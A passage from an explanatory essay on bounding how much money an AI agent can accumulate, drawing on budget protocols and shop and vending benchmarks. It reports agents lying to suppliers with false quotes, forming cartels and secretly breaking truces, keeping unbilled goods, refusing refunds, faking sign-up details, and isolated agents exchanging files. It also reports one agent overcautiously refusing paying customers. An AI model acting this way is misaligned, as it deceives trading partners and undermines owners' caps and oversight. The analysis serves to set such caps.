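Liu and Winter describe protocols with this structure, in which experimenters alternate a non-free operation with free ones to produce entanglement, coherence or work. They also prove that free processing before or after N can't increase Δ, so an agent gains nothing by preparing cleverly for each use.

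The maximum gain per use, Δ, has to cover every state the agent might be in. Suppose a promotion doubles the money in the agent's account. A test on an empty account would show no gain, but an agent with $60 gains $60 and a richer agent gains more. Δ is infinite, so counting uses doesn't limit the total gain. If the promotion instead adds at most $10 per use, Δ is $10, and 20 uses add at most $200.

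The maximum also has to cover agents that hold other goods, because an operation may be worth more when combined with them. Liu and Winter therefore define a "complete" version of Δ, in which N acts on one part of a larger system. This version also covers parallel uses, since the agent could get the same result by performing them one after another.

For the example agent, selling a report for $9 raises d + 3g + 6r by $3. An owner who can stop sales after n reports can therefore limit the gain from sales to 3n dollars, just as limited demand did when each customer bought only once.

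### Fifty dollars a day

Suppose the example agent starts with $60 and nothing else. It can receive money through only one payment channel, which admits at most $50 a day. Nothing the agent does by itself creates dollars, so after 30 days it holds at most

60 + 30 × 50 = $1,560.

This limit holds whatever the agent sells and however gullible its customers are. If it sells five reports a day at $9 each, it takes in $45 a day, spends $30 a day on GPU-hours and has $510 after 30 days. Tips, loans or fraud could bring its balance closer to $1,560, but not above it.

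The channel also prevents compound growth. An agent that starts with $60 and increases its money by 25% a day, as in the example of buying GPU-hours at night and selling them by day, would have over $48,000 after 30 days. With the channel, its money grows by at most $50 a day. The limit on its total still rises, reaching $18,310 after a year. An owner who wants a permanent ceiling has to withdraw the surplus or close the channel once it has admitted a certain total.

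The owner must also define a day precisely. If the allowance resets at midnight and the agent starts at noon, 30 full days include parts of 31 calendar days, so the limit is $1,610.

### Second accounts and payment in kind

The calculation is wrong if the agent can open a second account. With two accounts limited to $50 a day each, it could hold $3,060 after 30 days, and with one unmetered account there is no limit. The owner's records for the first account would still be correct but would cover only part of what the agent holds. A customer who agrees to keep money for the agent creates the same problem, so the owner has to count such a promise at full value when the agent receives it.

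The agent can avoid the channel without a second account if customers pay it in GPU-hours. Suppose it spends its $60 on 20 GPU-hours, and customers pay 3 GPU-hours for each report instead of $9. Each report takes 2 GPU-hours to produce. If the agent produces and sells as many reports as it can once a day, it holds 1,135 GPU-hours after ten days. At $3 each, these are worth $3,405, and no dollars have come in through the channel. The $1,560 limit on dollars still holds, but the agent's GPU-hours are worth more than twice that.

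The owner can fix this by pricing every good and applying the $50 allowance to the total value that comes in. At $3 per GPU-hour, a payment of 3 GPU-hours counts as $9, so the agent can accept at most five such payments a day. The limit of $1,560 then applies to d + 3g + 6r, which includes the agent's GPU-hours and reports.

This rule also counts the GPU-hours the agent buys. To make and sell one report, the agent brings in $6 of GPU-hours and then a $9 payment, which uses $15 of its allowance, so it can sell only three reports a day. If the owner instead subtracts the value of what the agent gives up in each exchange, buying GPU-hours at $3 counts as zero and selling a report counts as $9 − $6 = $3. The agent can then sell 16 reports a day under the same limit of $1,560.

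Subtracting outgoing goods is safe only if the agent can't produce them more cheaply than the prices assume. If it can sell copies of one report, the owner should price reports at zero, as with other copyable goods, and count the full $9 from each sale. An owner who is unsure can skip the subtraction, which makes the rule stricter for the agent but never breaks the limit.

The inequality holds even if the prices don't match the market, because any profit the agent makes on a trade passes through the meter. But the prices determine how much the limit allows. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1,560 allows 520 GPU-hours. If the market price later rises to $10, those GPU-hours would be worth $5,200 to a buyer, although the money could come in through the channel only slowly.

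Some payments in kind are hard to detect with any meter. An agent that pays $1 for a $3 GPU-hour has received $2 through the discount. A customer can also compensate the agent with a password or useful advice in an ordinary message. The owner can limit such payments only by restricting which messages the agent receives or what it can do with what it learns.

### Budgets that software enforces

Existing budget software for AI agents mostly measures what they spend, which can limit growth only indirectly. Suppose a ledger lets the example agent spend $60 in total. The agent buys 20 GPU-hours, writes ten reports and sells them for $90. The ledger shows that the budget is spent, but the agent has more money than it started with. It can't reinvest the $90, so compound growth stops. But how much it earns per dollar spent depends on its customers, whose payments the ledger doesn't record.

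The table compares three systems.

| System | What it counts | Whether earnings or loans can enter | What is outside the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts of Ye and Tan | tokens, calls, rounds, searches, computing time and dollars used | there is no rule for them | money the agent receives; the size of a call until it ends |
| *Token Budgets* | dollars spent on language-model calls, as the provider reports them | only if authorized code creates a new budget | calls from outside the program; any error in the provider's figures |
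| Protocol of Zhu and Wang | rights to spend money, make calls or take other limited actions | only if the issuer makes a new grant | anything the agent does without using the gateway |

#### Dividing a budget among agents

Under Ye and Tan's contracts, when an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out must add up to no more than its own. Agents that finish under budget return the rest to a shared pool. The test of this rule covered 50 research topics. For each topic, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) shared at most 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The budgets handed out never exceeded the total. This was also the test in which one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000. That overrun didn't break the rule, which covers the tokens agents are allowed to use rather than the tokens they actually use.

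An owner can allow for such overruns if the gain per use is bounded. If no call can use more than m tokens, an agent with a limit of b uses less than b + m before the monitor stops it. Three agents with a combined budget of B then use less than B + 3m. If each call can use up to 10,000 tokens, an owner who wants the three agents' total to stay below 100,000 should hand out only 70,000.

Ye and Tan also tested limits on pairs of agents that wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. Some runs had a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and the agents received updates on their remaining budget. The other runs had no token limit and allowed up to six rounds. The limits reduced average token use from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate was 52.9% with the limits and 60.0% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

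The token limit probably had little to do with this saving. With limits, the variance in token use was 10.1 million. A single run near 50,000 tokens would have pushed it above 30 million, so it seems no run came close to the limit. The saving more likely came from the smaller number of rounds and the budget updates.

#### Budgets that a program cannot copy

Before each call, the software in *Token Budgets* makes a deliberately high estimate of what the call will use. It refuses the call if the budget can't cover that estimate. Otherwise, it reserves the estimated amount and returns whatever is left after the call.

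The software also prevents programs from copying a budget. It uses Rust, a language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Once a part delegates a budget, it no longer has it. Code that copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after giving it away does not compile. Code can still discard a budget, since this can only reduce spending. In resource-theory terms, discarding a budget is free but copying it is not, so a budget can have positive value.

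To test this protection, *Token Budgets* compares ways of letting several agents draw on one budget at once. A carelessly written Python version overspent in all 30 runs. The Rust version never overspent, but neither did a Python counter with a proper lock, which makes agents update the balance one at a time. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked just as well. The Rust version's advantage is therefore that the compiler catches programming mistakes before the agents run.

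The dollar limit holds only if the estimates are high enough. By default, the software reserves four to six times the actual cost, so much of the budget sits unused while calls are in progress. A more exact method reserves about the right amount but adds roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. The estimates can be too low for models that reason before they answer, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the caller's output limit doesn't cover. For these models, *Token Budgets* recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls.

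#### Payments with an unknown outcome

Zhu and Wang's protocol is designed for payments that may or may not have gone through. Every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six states:

- available to spend;
- in transit to another agent;
- reserved for an operation that hasn't started;
- quarantined, because an operation may have gone through;
- committed, because an operation did go through;
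- forfeited, because the owner has given up on finding out.

The six amounts always add up to the budget the issuer granted. When the coordinator has permission for two payments, worker B's payment puts one unit in the committed state. If the reply to worker A is lost, A's unit goes into quarantine, which leaves no unit for a third payment. A's unit stays in quarantine indefinitely unless the gateway certifies that the payment didn't happen and can't happen later. With this safeguard, an owner may permanently lose the use of a unit that nobody spent.

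Zhu and Wang also prove a balance inequality for any group of agents in the system. Together, the group's unspent, spent and forfeited units can't outnumber the units that entered it. Because the protocol tracks each unit individually, a unit that leaves the group and returns counts only once, whereas a simple meter on incoming payments would count it twice.

They also show that two branches of a system can't both be free to spend the last unit while they are out of contact. Neither can tell whether the other has already spent it, so both might spend it. The owner therefore has to divide the budget beforehand. If the $50 payment channel runs on two servers, each server likewise needs its own share of the allowance, such as $25 a day, in case they lose contact.

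The proofs assume that agents can't bypass the gateway and that it reports outcomes correctly. Zhu and Wang checked the design by exploring a limited range of states and by deliberately crashing a small two-process system. These checks caught a faulty version that refunded payments after a timeout. They did not involve a deployed system or a language model, so it is still unknown whether the gateway could cover everything a real agent can do.

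The protocol could also control how an agent reinvests its earnings. If the issuer grants the example agent $60 at the start and then up to $50 a day from its receipts, the agent can spend at most $1,560 through the gateway in 30 days. Someone still has to meter the agent's receipts to limit how much it holds.

### Whether the agent can keep the account

Asking the agent to track its own budget would be simpler. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models could predict their own resource use. The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each worked in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, searches for information, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space.

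The researchers recorded each agent doing the task without a budget limit. They then replayed the recording to the same model one turn at a time, told it how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Asking afterwards kept the resources used to make estimates separate from those used for the task.

In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that succeeded, the actual remaining cost fell within the model's predicted range at most about half the time, and in one combination it never did. In runs that failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

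Models that were better at a task were not much better at predicting the resources it would use. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but they apply this figure to the accuracy of the predicted ranges in one place and to predictions of success in another. In the search task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more accurate ranges. For the warehouse's spending, projecting from the average so far often worked as well as asking the model.

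The predictions still have some use. Stopping a run when the model predicted that the task was impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training a small model on such predictions raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, its predicted ranges contained the amount actually used only 47% of the time.

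Because the researchers told the models what they had already used, these results concern forecasting and don't show whether agents can keep accurate records. An owner who meters spending from outside doesn't need the agent's forecast, but reserving money before each call requires an estimate. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they let the agent start calls that the budget can't cover. *Token Budgets* estimates the cost from the length of the text and adds a margin, instead of relying on the model.

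Being able to keep accurate records would not be enough either if the agent had a reason to falsify them. Zhu and Wang note that when an agent's own report is the only evidence, their protocol can keep the ledger consistent but can't guarantee it matches the actual cost. If an agent received $50 and reported $40, the ledger would still balance.

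## Comparing the model with what AI agents have done

An owner who can't rely on the agent's own accounts can use records that other people keep, such as bank statements, invoices and customers' messages. A modeler can also use these records to check a list of free operations, in three steps:

1. Write down every change in the agent's holdings, including goods and debts as well as money.
2. Mark each change that no operation on the list, and no combination of them, could produce.
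3. Work out what each marked change does to the total value at the model's prices.

Suppose the example agent starts with $100 and 10 GPU-hours. It can buy GPU-hours for $3, sell them for $2.50 and sell reports for $5.50. With dollars, GPU-hours and reports priced at 1, 2.75 and 5.50, the agent can reach at most $127.50. The table shows an invented week.

| Event | Change in (d, g, r) | On the list? | Change in total value |
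|---|---|---|---|
| buys 4 GPU-hours | (−12, +4, 0) | yes | −$1.00 |
| writes 3 reports | (0, −6, +3) | yes | $0 |
| sells 2 reports | (+11, 0, −2) | yes | $0 |
| gives a report to an unhappy client | (0, 0, −1) | yes, as discarding | −$5.50 |
| gets $4 from the provider by complaining | (+4, 0, 0) | no | +$4.00 |

The agent ends the week with $103 and 8 GPU-hours, worth $125 in total. Someone who compared only the first and last totals would find nothing wrong, because the free report hides the $4. But if complaining works every time, the $127.50 limit no longer holds. The modeler therefore has to check every entry, especially for unlisted changes that raise the total.

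### Shops with real money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that an agent ran for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now several generations old. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, restocked the shop for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler. Under the published instructions, which have a placeholder for the starting balance, the agent goes bankrupt if its balance falls below $0.

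The shop lost money. Employees persuaded Claudius to provide discount codes and give away goods, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It often quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying many cubes to sell at a loss. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got better tools, including a record of what it had paid for its stock. It also got shops in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

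After a second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Counting only discounts would have overstated the improvement, since refunds and credits also cost the shop revenue.

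Suppose a modeler had listed four operations for the shop: buying stock, selling it at the posted price, paying for labor and discarding anything. The table compares this list with events from both phases.

| Event | Effect on the shop | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| discounts, including sales below cost | it gets less money for an item | yes, as a full-price sale followed by discarding money |
| free chips and a free tungsten cube | it loses an item | yes, as discarding |
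| instructions to pay an invented account | it may lose an item and get nothing | yes, as discarding |
| store credit | it owes goods | no |
| payment before the shop orders an item | it gains dollars and owes goods | no |
| a planned contract on the price of onions | it may gain dollars or owe them | no |
| recognition of an employee as chief executive | someone else can give it orders | no |

The list already covered the events that cost the shop most, because an agent that can discard goods can also sell them too cheaply. Most of the operations missing from the list involve debts. Anthropic made one of these possible by giving Claudius a tool for collecting payment before it ordered goods. The tool protected the shop from customers who didn't pay, but it also let the agent use customers' money as credit.

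The onion contract would have locked in a price of $0.65 per pound for 400 pounds, or $260. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it fell, the customer would pay the shop. The shop could gain at most $260, but its losses had no limit. At $1.65 per pound, for example, it would owe $400. Both agents were ready to go ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agents' software thus allowed the contract, but the list of legal operations did not include it.

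The event in the last row of the table happened during a vote to name the chief executive agent. An employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one name. Claudius then announced that a different employee, Mihir, had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in. A bundle of dollars and stock leaves out another resource, the right to approve spending.

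An employee who got a free tungsten cube from Claudius gained a valuable good and gave up nothing. If that employee had been an AI agent with a cap on its holdings, the gift would have been the kind of operation that breaks the cap. The surplus bound assumes that trading partners refuse deals that leave them worse off, but Claudius repeatedly accepted such deals.

Even an ordinary discount could remove the example agent's $127.50 limit. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. If the example agent's cloud provider used a similar agent for sales, and that agent offered the same discount, the price of a GPU-hour would fall from $3 to $2.25. The marketplace pays $2.50, so the example agent could keep buying and reselling GPU-hours at a profit forever.

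Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

### Fifteen businesses with bank accounts

Newer models have had more freedom with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invented and ran 15 businesses, including one that sold energy-code reports to builders. Faisal (2026) recounts in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business started on November 30, 2026 with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email. The agents could also create more agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required delivery within 24 hours.

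Every business lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, which implies they spent about $3,568, not counting the cost of running the models.

| Model | Businesses | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It declined to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 spent heavily on advertising, and 1.7% of people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

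These losses are weak evidence about what the agents could earn, because 77 hours is a short time to start a business. The record is more useful for finding operations to include in the model. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. An agent that invents personal details may be able to open extra accounts, and the earlier limits on welcome bonuses, free trials and payment channels all depended on the number of accounts. All three models had a browser, so a modeler who wants an upper bound on what they can obtain should include false sign-ups for all of them, even though only one made any.

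### A simulated year

Simulations let researchers test models for longer without risking money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and some customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Only the final bank balance counts toward the score.

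GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance, about $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three newer models, each of which ran the simulation six times. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. These balances are before the fees for running the models, which were $810 per run for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Agents that had to pay these fees would have less money, so leaving the fees out can't make a cap too low.

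The agents raised their balances in several ways that a list of posted prices would leave out:

- **False quotes.** Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price.
- **Goods that nobody charged for.** GPT-6 Sol kept them, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.
- **Broken promises.** GPT-6 Sol promised to withdraw certain stock from sale and then sold it.
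- **Unpaid refunds.** Grok 4.7 refused most customers' requests for refunds.

For the example agent, a false quote could have the same effect as the 25% discount. If the cloud provider lowered its price by the same proportion as the soda supplier did, a GPU-hour would cost $2.22, again less than the marketplace pays. A modeler should therefore list the lowest price a supplier might accept, whether the agent gets it by bargaining honestly or by lying.

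A duplicate shipment has a smaller effect if it happens only once. Ten extra GPU-hours would be worth $27.50 at the prices used above, raising the agent's limit from $127.50 to $155. If suppliers repeat the mistake and the agent keeps the goods, the limit rises each time.

A simulation can show that a model will try a false quote, but not that a real supplier would believe it. Simulated suppliers may be easier or harder to fool than people. Under the inclusion rule, an owner setting a cap should still list the operation.

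### Agents in the same market

*Vending-Bench Arena* puts several agents in one simulated market. Each runs its own vending machine at the same location and gets its own score, but they can email and trade with each other. In four games between the three newer models, GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. All three made less than they had when playing alone.

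Agents can avoid some of this competition by agreeing on prices. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model once noted that price-fixing could break US antitrust law, but later made similar proposals.

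A cartel removes any limit that depended on competition. In the earlier example, each of the 40 customers valued a report at $12, but a rival's price of $10 lowered the agent's limit from $460 to $380. If the agent and its rival agree to charge $12, the limit goes back to $460. The surplus bound still holds, because customers who pay $12 for something worth $12 to them are no worse off.

Deceiving the other members of a cartel is different, because they can end up worse off than if they had never joined. Andon Labs counted 11 truces broken by Claude Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 5 ended one agreement with Kimi K3 but didn't tell it for a week, during which both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices. Claude Opus 5 also started a wholesale business unasked, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed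 its retail prices. A list of operations for an ordinary vending machine would omit sales to competitors and the influence over their prices that came with those sales.

### Whether the boundary held

In both phases of Project Vend, people controlled much of what crossed the agent's boundary. In the first phase, Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, so its messages to wholesalers went only to Andon Labs. In the second, Claudius could browse real websites but couldn't pay on them, so a person had to make each purchase. These restrictions limited what Claudius could do, regardless of what customers persuaded it to try. The agents in *Make Me a Million-Bench* had their own debit cards, so nobody had to approve each payment.

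A modeler must also decide whether to draw the boundary around one agent or a group. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files during an OpenAI evaluation that July. A separate limit for each agent relies on the same assumption of isolation, although the evaluation did not involve money.

Suppose an owner runs 1,200 copies of the example agent, each with a limit of $127.50. If the copies can pass money and goods to one another, one of them could end up with as much as $153,000. The group's total is still limited, as long as nothing of value enters from outside. Even two copies could pool their money to get past a limit that depends on a threshold, such as the $6 needed to start in the $9 market.

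Even if the agents can exchange only messages and files, the owner still has to count what they learn. An agent that finds a password, or a way to write reports with fewer GPU-hours, can share it with all the others. A record of each agent's bank balance would not show this information until an agent used it to make money.

### How quickly a record ages

Andon Labs has run many models through Vending-Bench 2, so readers can see how well an older model's record would have predicted a newer one's behavior. The table lists several Claude models and then several GPT models, each group in order of release.

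| Model | Average balance | What Andon Labs found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | deception and price cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | deception and attempts to gain power over rivals |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | lower than Opus 4.7 | fewer cartels and no deception |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | false quotes and cartels |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | false quotes but no cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | no false quotes |
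| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | no lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lies to suppliers |

An owner who had studied only GPT models before GPT-6 Sol would have had no reason from these tests to list false quotes. An operation can also disappear and come back, as happened with Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no deception of the kind the company had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. But the next month, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5, a newer Claude model, lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A modeler should therefore keep an operation on the list once any comparable agent has performed it, even if the latest model has stopped.

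Balances can change just as quickly. Grok 4.3 started with $500 and ended its year with an average of $35. Grok 4.5 averaged $3,887, Grok 4.6 $9,047 and Grok 4.7 $10,537. All four models faced the same test, so the opportunities that Grok 4.7 used were probably available to Grok 4.3 too. An owner who had seen only Grok 4.3's results might still have thought a cap was unnecessary. A limit based on Grok 4.3's balances would have failed for the later models, while one calculated from the simulation's rules would have covered both Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7.

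### What a missing entry shows

These tests include few runs. If a model never uses false quotes in six independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 39% per run, by the calculation used earlier for 1,000 recorded runs. A model that colluded in half of all arena games would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting through four games without colluding. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the price. This rule excludes honest mistakes but may miss some lies.

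More runs would better estimate how often a model does something, but wouldn't necessarily show whether it can. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times, which is good evidence that it tends to avoid cartels in this simulation and equally good evidence that the option was open to it. A list of free operations used to set a limit on what the agent can obtain should therefore include collusion.

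Some opportunities do not appear in the accounts. In the first phase of Project Vend, a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop's accounts therefore include no such trade, although a more capable agent would probably have made the $85. A modeler can find such operations by reading the messages as well as the accounts.

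An agent may also not perform an operation because nobody has given it a reason to. Anthropic notes that discounts fell in the second phase partly because its employees had grown tired of asking for them. If new customers started asking, the discounts might return without any change to the agent.

Results may also differ between tests of the same model. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, and Andon Labs published its findings about false quotes and broken truces five days later. Both can be accurate because the companies tested the model in different situations. Some people discount Andon Labs' findings because a model may behave differently if it knows it is in a simulation. Petersson, of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business.

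Even the best result so far may be far below what is possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average balance. An owner who based a cap on the highest balance on the leaderboard would be assuming that no agent will find that strategy. The $63,000 isn't a safe upper limit either, because another strategy might earn more.
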